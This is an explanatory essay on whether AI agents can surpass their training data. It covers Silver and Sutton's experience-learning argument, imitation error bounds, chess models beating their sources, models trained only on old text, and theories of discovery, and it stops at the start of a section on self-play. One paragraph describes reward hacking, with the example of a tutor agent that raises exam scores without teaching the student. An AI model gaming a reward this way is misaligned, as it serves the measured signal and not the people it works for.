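# Why AI agents that learn beyond their training data matter, and when such learning works

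## The argument for learning beyond human data

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text that people wrote, and in doing so picks up much of what those people knew. Developers then usually train it further by having it attempt tasks and learn from the results. Learning beyond human data is the idea that this later training can enable a system to surpass the people whose writing it learned from. Silver and Sutton (2025) made the best-known case for this idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, and received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

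### The basic concepts

Suppose a person who has never cooked learns from a shelf of cookbooks. The recipes, with many soups and few soufflés, are this person's *training distribution*, meaning the range of examples a learner learned from and how often each kind appears. If every recipe was written at sea level, a kitchen high in the mountains is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning it differs from the training examples in a way that matters for the task. Water boils at a lower temperature there, so beans take longer to cook. A kitchen with blue tiles is not OOD in this sense, even if no cookbook includes one, because the tiles don't affect the cooking.

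*Pretraining* is like reading a shelf of cookbooks until one can guess the next line of any recipe. A language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the token the human writer used more likely. The result, before any further training, is a *base model*. During pretraining, the writer's text counts as the correct answer even if the recipe makes a bad dish.

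An *agent* is a system that acts in an environment, observes what happens and acts again, like a cook who stirs, tastes and adds salt. Its *experience* is the record of those actions and their results. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action. The cook's policy might be "turn the heat down when the onions brown". An AI agent's policy is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A *reward* is a number that measures how well things went, such as the diners' marks out of ten. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is trying different actions and keeping the changes that raise the reward, as when the cook varies the dish each night and keeps the changes that raised the marks.

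Reinforcement learning (RL) is difficult partly because the score can arrive only after a long series of actions, without showing which of them caused a bad result. The agent must also try new actions to improve on the best it has found, even though many of them will turn out worse. But RL needs only a way to score actions, not examples of the right ones as imitation does, so it can learn actions that nobody has demonstrated.

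### What "beyond" can mean

When people say a system has exceeded its training data, they may mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One is *outperforming the sources*: doing a task better than the people who supplied the examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Their definition, which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, also use, is a simple inequality. Let R(f) be the average reward that a person or model f earns on a chosen set of test tasks. A model h that learned from k experts outperforms its sources when

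R(h) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)).

A model should be compared with the best contributor to its training data, since beating the average contributor is a much weaker result. This requires scores for the two on the same tasks, which chess ratings provide. For a model trained on the web, nobody knows who the best contributor was, so researchers have to recruit experts as stand-ins.

Another meaning is *solving unfamiliar tasks*, those unlike any training example. A high score alone is weak evidence of this unless we know what the training data contained and can show that the test differs from it in a way that matters. Abreu and colleagues adopt the strictest version, in which no test input could have occurred in training. They could guarantee this because they used a fictional world. They took a network of facts modelled on Wikidata, had a language model replace the real names with fictional ones,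 and gave each simulated expert only some of the facts. Test questions required combining two facts that no single expert had, such as who someone's employer is and where that employer was born. Such guarantees are rare for web-sized training sets, and an old problem with changed numbers is easily mistaken for a new one.

The most demanding meaning is *discovery*, producing knowledge that nobody had, not just knowledge that the contributors to the data lacked. A claim of discovery needs a check of correctness other than agreement with existing texts, and a search of the record to show that nobody found the result earlier. Someone must also judge that the result was worth having, since the product of two random forty-digit numbers is probably new but of no interest to anyone.

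In practice, outperforming experts and making discoveries don't always go together. A chess model can beat every player in its data using only ideas those players knew. A system that is worse than the experts on average can still make a discovery if one attempt in ten thousand succeeds and there is a way to identify it.

### The Bitter Lesson

The idea behind the 2025 argument goes back at least to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which described a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then the gains level off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program.

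In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go some twenty years later, combined with *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built with knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton concluded that search and learning seem to keep improving as computation grows, and that researchers should aim for agents that "discover like we can" and stop building in what people have already found.

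This is a track record, and it may not continue. Its clearest cases also had an unambiguous measure of success, such as whether a system won a game or transcribed a word correctly.

Language models fit the pattern only partly. They owe their power to a simple method and enormous computation, as the essay recommends, but they absorb human knowledge. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel pointed out that people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that systems learning from experience would probably supersede language models, which would make them another instance of the lesson. A year later, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with Sutton and a former student, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example.

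### Silver and Sutton's argument

Silver and Sutton write in the style of a manifesto, without numbering their steps. Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the sources that could still improve a strong agent.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in that data, because they lie outside what people currently understand.
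3. An agent's own experience improves as the agent does. A stronger agent reaches harder situations and so generates more instructive data, while any fixed procedure for manufacturing data soon falls behind.
4. Grounded rewards remove the ceiling set by human raters. A *grounded reward* measures the consequences of an action, where a rater judges the action beforehand.
5. Therefore agents that learn mainly from experience can surpass people in many domains.

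The agents they have in mind differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. They call the first *streams*. A chatbot mostly works in short episodes, answering a question and carrying little over to the next exchange. An experiential agent would run in one continuous stream for months or years. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and adjusts its advice to long-term trends. This length matters because a step that eventually helps may look useless, or even harmful, in the short run.

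The agent's *actions and observations* would also extend beyond conversation. It would run code, call other programs, operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, or control a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm. It could then try things and see what happens, whereas a system confined to dialogue depends on what its users report.

*Rewards* are grounded when they come from the consequences of an action, and human opinions can qualify. If an expert reads a cake recipe and approves it, the approval is a prior judgement, whereas a report on the taste from someone who has eaten the cake is a grounded reward. Other grounded signals include exam results, resting heart rate, the tensile strength of a material, and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton also sketch how a user could steer an agent that learns from such signals. If the user asks to get fitter, a neural network turns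 the request into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, which the agent optimises. The user later reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback corrects the combination if it was a bad one. A small amount of human feedback would in this way direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

The last feature is *planning and reasoning* that does not simply copy human thought. Current language models reason by writing out intermediate steps in words. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for this, and they worry that agents trained on human reasoning will inherit its errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each stage by running experiments. An agent would do something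 similar with a *world model*, a component that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to, including the reward, and that changes when the predictions turn out wrong.

RL programs reached or passed human level at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II well before chatbots arrived, but they did not grow into general agents. Silver and Sutton's explanation is that those programs learned in simulators, on closed problems with a single, exactly defined reward. They argue that the methods did not transfer to reality, where problems are open-ended and have many rewards, most of them seemingly ill-defined. Human text then offered the breadth that game-playing programs lacked, and the field largely moved over to it. Several RL techniques now looked dispensable, because human raters replaced learned estimates of future reward and knowledge absorbed from text reduced the need to explore. Silver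 and Sutton think the field also gave up something valuable, a system's ability to discover things for itself, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They expect agents that operate in the real digital world to recover that ability without losing the breadth.

### How well the premises hold

The best-known estimate broadly supports the claim that useful data is running out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at around 300 trillion tokens, and projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. According to a Chinese news report, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton went further in a July 2026 speech, saying that transferring knowledge from people to machines had already reached its limit.

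The obvious reply is that better methods can extract more from the same text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports a test that limited the raw text to 10 billion tokens and trained two models of equal size for 40 billion tokens each. One model made four passes through the plain text, while the other made a single pass through a version that a language model had expanded with written reasoning. Both improved at a similar rate at first, but then the model trained on plain text slowed or stalled while the other kept improving, most visibly in mathematics. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) accepts that scaling on text is near a hard limit and points to other ways to get more from the available text, such as stronger safeguards against memorising and combining several models.

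The shortage is real but less severe than the essay suggests. The argument also depends on this premise less than on any other, because even an endless supply of human text would not contain undiscovered drugs. And a model wrote the extra material in the padded text, so that text is already not purely human data.

New theorems and technologies are, almost by definition, missing from human data. People infer from this that a system trained on such data cannot reach them, but that inference can be tested. A result that appears in no text may still follow from several texts taken together. In mathematics, the extreme case, a new theorem follows from axioms that have been in print for decades, and only the search for a proof and a way to check it are missing. For a new drug, no amount of reasoning over old papers can replace observing what the molecule does in a patient. The premise that human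 data lacks the necessary knowledge is therefore much stronger for discoveries that depend on new observations than for those that can be derived from what is already written.

Silver and Sutton are inconsistent about how strong a limit they mean. They write that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, but later that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". If going beyond human knowledge means outperforming the sources, the chess model already counts against this claim. So does an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, in which a hundred simulated experts each knew only a fifth of the facts. A model trained on all of them answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly, because the experts' errors were independent and the most common answer was usually right. The experiment is not evidence of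 discovery, though, since around twenty of the experts already knew each fact.

Whether experience improves along with the agent is also an empirical question, and in some settings the effect is large. AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. But an agent that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. Patel raised a version of this problem with Sutton, arguing that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and RL can build on those. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a first guess has to be a guess at some truth, and that a system trained only to say what people say has no goal and therefore no standard of truth. Sutton added that nothing in principle forbids starting from human knowledge, but that in practice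 it has always gone badly because researchers get locked into it.

The evidence is more mixed than that. AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view because it learned Go without human games, but AlphaProof, which the essay itself presents as a model, began with human proofs, as Patel's view would suggest. Sutton's collaborator Khurram Javed has since taken a milder position, telling Sequoia Capital that any amount of pretraining is fine and that the mistake is to stop learning once the model is in use. Accepting pretraining removes much of the disagreement about whether agents should start from human data.

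Javed and Sutton reject artificial data as a substitute for experience because human engineers must decide which artificial data is good, so human expertise stays the bottleneck. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, with good results. Javed responded by asking how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and to fix them each time they failed to match real roads. His argument rests on what he and Sutton call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation will need correcting during use. The hypothesis is a good reason to keep learning from experience, but it is also a reason to expect slow progress wherever experience is physical. Silver and Sutton concede, for example, that a drug trial can't be finished overnight.

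Half of the premise about rewards is nearly a matter of logic. If the reward is a rater's opinion of an action, a strategy the rater underrates earns a low reward, and training steers the agent away from it. The other half, that measured consequences will do better, is empirical. A measured signal only stands in for what people want, and a capable learner may raise the signal without delivering what they want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might drill the exam and leave the student unable to order lunch in the language. Silver and Sutton compare this to people gaming the goals set for them. They rely on users' feedback to correct it, but don't promise that the feedback always will. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) agrees that powerful AI will consist of RL agents but strongly disputes that anyone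 knows how to make such agents follow human wishes.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that what worked on closed problems will work on open ones. The essay relies mostly on achievements in games and formal mathematics, where checking a result is easy and exact. Sutton made the same distinction when Patel brought up AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the empirical world from consequences.

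The essay held that the technology of 2025, with suitably chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. By July 2026 Sutton was presenting a design called OaK (for "options and knowledge"), in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton admitted nobody could build it yet and thought general AI might be five, ten or even twenty years away.

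## What a model can learn from human examples alone

Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars knew the main weakness of imitation long before chatbots existed. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, which nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. The program copies the driver well but not perfectly, and at some point it steers slightly too far to the left. Its own mistake has now taken it out of distribution, because the car is close to the edge of the road, where the recordings offer nothing to copy. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further until it ends up in the ditch.

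### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task. Let ε be the average rate at which the copy departs from the expert, measured in the situations the expert gets into. If a bad step costs at most 1, the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

εT².

The proof starts by adding up the chance of a mistake at each step, which shows that the copy makes at least one mistake with probability at most εT. After a mistake, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, where its low error rate is no longer guaranteed. In the worst case every remaining step is bad, which gives at most T bad steps. Multiplying this by the probability of a mistake bounds the expected number of bad steps by εT².

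With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so a copy that agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time may still get every step wrong. This can happen if the copy always errs on the first step and would match the expert on the other 99. Its average error is 1 percent, but if the first error puts the car in a ditch, all hundred steps are bad. In a milder case, the copy has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one. It then errs in 63 percent of runs, and on average about 37 of the hundred steps are bad.

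*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineer trains a first copy on the expert's recordings and lets it drive. The expert then labels each situation the copy got into with the right action. The engineer adds these labelled situations to the recordings, retrains on everything, and repeats. The data now includes situations at the edge of the road and shows how to steer back. If the copy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the expected number of mistakes is about εT, which is 1 for the same numbers.

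The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the full bound has an extra factor for how much a single wrong action can add to later errors. If the first mistake takes the car over a cliff, that factor is as large as T and the advantage disappears. An error rate of 1 percent is also harder to reach in the messy situations a learner gets itself into than in those an expert encounters. Still, in the racing game Super Tux Kart, DAgger produced a driver that stayed on the track after 15 rounds, while a driver trained only on expert laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from.

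Like the driving program, a language model learns from what people did, in this case the text they wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. After it writes one wrong line in a proof, it must continue a text that no competent mathematician would have written. Answers run to thousands of tokens, so quadratic growth would cause severe problems even at tiny error rates. In practice models do much better than that. Human text contains many mistakes followed by corrections, so it shows some ways to recover. The theory has also become less pessimistic. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the measure of error that language models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model capable of representing that expert, they proved a guarantee that worsens only in proportion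 to T.

DAgger and reinforcement learning both train the learner in situations it reaches itself, but DAgger relies on an expert's opinion of what to do there, while reinforcement learning uses a reward. Training in these situations makes a system more reliable at things people already do well, which is a good argument for learning from experience even where nobody hopes to exceed human ability.

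### How a copy can outplay its sources

A model that learns by copying people can outperform the best person it copied. The standard example is the chess model of Zhang and colleagues, and how it works can be explained with simple arithmetic.

Researchers trained several chess models on games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

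The gain came from a setting called *temperature*, which controls how a model chooses a move from its probabilities. If the model gives a move probability p, at temperature τ it plays that move with a frequency proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, it plays each move about as often as the players in its data would. As τ approaches zero, it nearly always plays the move with the highest probability.

For example, a typical player might find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and make each of three blunders 20 percent of the time. The model would then find the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of τ = 1, 57 percent at τ = 0.5, and 99.7 percent at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which is the best one here because the players' errors are split among three blunders.

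Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a low temperature is necessary. At τ = 1, a model that perfectly imitates a group of players earns the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best player's reward.

Low-temperature sampling helps only if the right move is the most common choice in the positions that matter, which requires people's errors to differ. If 60 percent of players make the same mistake, a low-temperature model makes it almost every time and so does worse than the players. This is consistent with the failure at 1500, because Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the data from stronger players, which leaves fewer separate errors to cancel out. Most middle-game positions are new to the model, so it can't simply count the moves people made in them. It has to estimate the frequencies accurately by generalising from similar positions.

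Abreu and colleagues later called this mechanism skill *denoising* and described two others. In skill *selection*, contributors are good at different things, and the model learns whose answer suits which question. A model trained on a plumber's answers about pipes and a doctor's answers about rashes can beat either of them across both subjects, even though it is no better than the doctor on rashes. In skill *generalisation*, the model combines what different contributors knew, as in the questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. Variety among the contributors helped in the team's experiments, though the kind that mattered depended on the mechanism.

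Denoising has a limit, however, because a strong move that hardly any player would consider gets a low probability, and lowering the temperature makes it even rarer. Repeating the process doesn't obviously help. A second model trained on the first model's low-temperature games would be copying a single, almost deterministic player, so there would be few separate errors to average out.

### Predicting a text and writing it

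In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a more radical argument against a human ceiling. He argued that pretraining requires a model to guess what comes next in a text before seeing it, which can be much harder than writing the text.

One of the examples uses a hash function, a procedure that scrambles a piece of text into a string of characters and is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists scrambled strings, each followed by the original word. The page's author started with the word and ran the function to get the string, but a model reading from left to right sees the string first and has to recover the word, which no person can do. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example. The researchers learned the result by running an experiment and reading an instrument, while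 a model given only the methods section would have to understand the subject well enough to predict the outcome.

The pretraining objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model becomes as capable as the people who wrote the text. This refutes the claim that a system trained to predict human writing must by definition stop at human level.

Training may not produce all of that ability, and Yudkowsky granted that GPT-4 was still less capable than people in many ways. A model that has to predict the input of a well-designed hash function from its output does best in practice to spread probability evenly over the possible characters and accept the loss. No series of small adjustments leads from there to reversing the function. Most of the available improvement is in predicting grammar, names, style and common knowledge.

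A model may also predict well without learning the underlying principle. According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. When they looked for the law of gravitation in what the model had learned, they found a different wrong formula for each system. The model was trained to predict orbits, and patterns that held within one system were evidently enough for that.

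A model's ability to predict doesn't always show up in what it writes. If a model can tell weak chess players from strong ones, it will play weakly when asked to continue a weak player's game. Low-temperature sampling brings out some of the better play. Later training on rewards can also do this, and part of the dispute about that training is whether it adds any ability the model didn't already have.

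### Models that have read only old text

Most arguments about what human text contains are hard to settle because modern training data includes the answers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested avoiding this problem by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Science and Technology Daily, he proposed this as a test for general AI at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

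The date is well chosen because much of the raw material for general relativity was already in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The geometry of curved spaces existed, along with the calculus it requires. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity accounts for that amount, which makes it an excellent check on the theory. The test covers whether a system can combine known things in a radically new way, but not whether it can make discoveries that need new measurements.

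In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of coming up with those assumptions. He distinguishes deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (inferring a rule from many cases) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). In his view, Einstein needed abduction, because he had too little data for induction, and deduction can't supply its own premises.

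The history seems about right, but the conclusion follows only if language models can do nothing except induction and deduction. A system could do a crude version of abduction by proposing a thousand hypotheses, most of them implausible, and testing each against Mercury's orbit. The test is supposed to find out whether a model trained on old text would ever propose the right one.

Several groups have built such models, though none is yet fit for the full test. The largest that its makers have described in detail is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

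On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed about half the gap in knowledge, and the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. In the most interesting test, Levine and colleagues showed both models a few short programs in Python, a language that dates from around 1990, then gave them new problems, with a hundred attempts at each. The twin, whose data included code, did far better. All of talkie's correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

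This success is modest, but memorization can hardly explain it. The vintage models also slowly improved at the task as training computation grew. The team raised Hassabis's question about general relativity but did not report an attempt at it.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce modern physics. In this project, called Machina Mirabilis, Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which led to general relativity. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not build on this, and most of its answers imitated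 period prose that sounded like physics.

On Zahavy's account, the elevator is a large part of the jump, so Hla had already given the model much of the help it was supposed to need. The results in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) suggest a more mundane explanation for the model's failure than a limit on how far imitation can go. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other historical models and two ordinary ones. The table gives some of their scores, in percent. The science questions are at school level. For the everyday scenes, a model must pick the sensible continuation of a short description, first in modern wording and then rewritten in the style of the 1800s.

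| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Harder science questions | Everyday scenes, modern wording | Everyday scenes, 1800s wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

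GPT-1900 scored about 25 percent on the harder school science questions, which is what guessing among four answers would score. A model that can't answer those questions was never going to invent general relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a stronger model could.

Small size only partly explains the weaknesses of TypewriterLM and talkie. Qwen3-4B, a modern Chinese model, has fewer parameters than either and beats both. It learned from about 36 trillion tokens, well over a hundred times as many as talkie. The old text also contains errors, because software had to read it off scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

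Some of talkie's apparent weakness comes from the tests. On scenes rewritten in 1800s prose, Qwen3-4B scored 12 points lower and talkie scored one point higher, which put them nearly level. Prose from the 1800s is somewhat out of distribution for a modern model, just as a modern exam is for a historical one.

Language matters too, probably more than the makers of these models have allowed for. talkie's training text is mainly English, and TypewriterLM's is entirely English. Einstein published in German, and the standard account of the calculus that general relativity uses appeared in French. A model trained on hardly any of this work is at a serious disadvantage in rediscovering the theory. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's data.

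The opposite problem is leakage, where text from after the cutoff date slips into the training data. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, although Levine and colleagues write that historical models are free of contamination by construction. The released version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text usually gets in through modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library catalogues. Newer scanning software that uses AI is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

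Luo and colleagues tried to measure this by asking each model about historical events and having another model judge whether the answers showed real knowledge. Under the lenient standard, talkie recognised 0.9 percent of events after its cutoff, or about nine out of 1,025. TypewriterLM recognised 0.6 percent of those after 1913, and GPT-1900 0.2 percent of those after 1900. These rates are rough lower bounds on leakage, since weak models also fail to recall most of the pre-cutoff text they were trained on. When answers also had to give the correct year, talkie could describe only about a third of the events before its cutoff, and the other two about 6 percent. The team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals catalogued under the year they first appeared.

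Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Claude, a modern model, graded talkie's answers, and GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building every answer from the vocabulary of a passage published before 1914.

Leakage would make a success suspect, since a single stray paragraph on curved spacetime in the training data could give the answer away. It can't explain a failure, but the model's lack of ability can, so the failures so far are weak evidence against discovery from old text. Talkie and its modern twin are the same size, so comparing them shows that talkie's trouble with Python comes from the data. The comparison can't show how a bigger talkie would perform.

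A fair test needs a much larger model. By the usual rule of thumb, training talkie took about a fifteenth of the computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In April, talkie's makers planned to release a historical model at GPT-3's level that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model comparable to the first ChatGPT. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie in September as one of the largest models of its kind. The amount of text written before 1911 is fixed, so a historical model trained on as much data as today's best systems may never exist.

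### Facts seen once, and a proposed limit on novelty

Two theoretical papers from 2026 address the same issue and reach very different conclusions. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) connect discovery to the number of what they call *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data.

The idea comes from a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting will be a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in a training set appear just once, many true facts of the same kind are probably missing from it.

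Kalai and Vempala used this in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. A *calibrated* model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must give some probability to statements it has never seen, and the share of monofacts indicates roughly how much. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally plausible and that nearly all are false. That is reasonable for facts that no rule determines, such as the year a novel came out. Under these assumptions, nearly every new statement a model produces is false.

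Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the assumption. In science some unseen statements are more plausible than others, because a new material may resemble known ones. They posit a *frontier* of candidates, each with a probability of being true, given the training data, that lies between α and β. Let μ be the share of monofacts, and let ρ be the fraction of the model's probability for unseen statements that falls outside the frontier, on mere noise. Leaving out the terms for calibration error and limited data, the expected probability D that an output is a discovery satisfies

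α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ.

If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, between 1 and 10 percent of the model's outputs should be discoveries. The model also produces falsehoods on the frontier in a fixed ratio to discoveries, somewhere between one and nine per discovery for these values, plus whatever noise it generates elsewhere. To avoid all false guesses about the frontier, a model would have to make no guesses about it.

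The experiments covered two tasks: proposing chemical formulas with given properties, and proposing changes to DNA sequences that produce a desired pattern of activity. The team varied the share of monofacts in the training data and counted how often a model exactly reproduced results published after its knowledge cutoff. More monofacts led to more exact matches in two families of models. The diversity of the training set didn't explain this effect, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

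This is good evidence that models can reach true answers missing from their data, and that the composition of the data affects how often they do. The models didn't make discoveries in the full sense, because people had already found every result that counted as a hit. The theory also assumes that the frontier exists, meaning that the world is regular enough for some unseen statements to be more plausible than noise. Otherwise the model would have nothing to find. This assumption is easy to accept in chemistry and genetics.

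The upper bound limits the probability that a single output is a discovery, so a system that can check its guesses may still collect many discoveries by making many guesses. The calibration error, left out above, raises the bound. Reinforcement learning moves probability away from the frequencies in the training text by design, so the bound is only a weak limit on a system that has had a lot of such training.

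Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue for a hard limit instead. They hold that a language model can only recombine or interpolate patterns in its training data, and they define a "novelty horizon" beyond which it can't work reliably. A task lies beyond the horizon if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it requires an output outside the *convex hull* of the training data, the region one can reach by taking weighted averages of examples;
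- it requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode;
- it concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training data ends.

The problem is that the definition treats "beyond the horizon" and "the model cannot reliably perform the task" as equivalent, so the conclusion follows only if each condition leads to failure. Kimuya and colleagues assert this more than they show it.

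A model can give correct answers outside the convex hull of its training data. For example, a straight line fitted to points on y = 2x with x between 1 and 10 gives the right answer at x = 20, well outside the hull. Whether a method extrapolates correctly depends on whether it has learned the right form of rule, not on the hull. In data with many dimensions, nearly every new example falls outside the hull of the training set, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), and image classifiers routinely handle such examples. Recombination is also very different from interpolation. Every formal proof, including those nobody has found yet, is a recombination of permitted steps.

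The causal condition is closer to true by definition, since a model that lacks the reasoning a task requires will presumably fail at it. But which causal knowledge a model can learn from text has to be tested, and text contains many descriptions of experiments and their results. As for the date, Einstein in 1911 had no access to the theories of 1915 either, so a theory's absence from the record doesn't by itself show that a reasoner can't reach it. Language models also contributed to solving open mathematical problems in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that reasoners can't go beyond the record.

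The paper's experiment is narrower than its conclusion. A GPT-5.2-class model wrote programs to generate data from a short circuit containing diodes, once with only basic details and once with the full procedure. The paper then compares the output with real measurements. In the real data, resistance calculated from voltage and current differed from its expected value by about 0.006 ohms, because each sensor has its own noise. In the first set of artificial data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity directly from the other. With the full procedure, the data stayed within the low-voltage range, where the diodes have little effect.

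Anyone tempted to use a chatbot's numbers in place of measurements should know about these mistakes. But generating independent noise takes a line or two of code, and the equation for a diode is in any electronics textbook. One kind of model failing on one circuit can't establish a limit for the whole architecture. Kimuya and colleagues also protect their claim from contrary evidence by requiring anyone who says a future model has crossed the horizon to identify a fundamental change in its design, not just better test scores.

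A weaker claim still holds, namely that neither an electrical engineer nor a language model can know how noisy a particular sensor is without measuring it. Kimuya and colleagues recommend changes that include access to physical simulators and continual learning from new experimental results, which is close to what Silver and Sutton want.

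## Producing better data through self-play and search

A chess model that trained on its own games would mostly learn to play as it already does. To improve, it needs games with better moves than it would choose without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, produced such games by searching through possible continuations before every move. It then trained its neural network to choose the moves found this way without searching.

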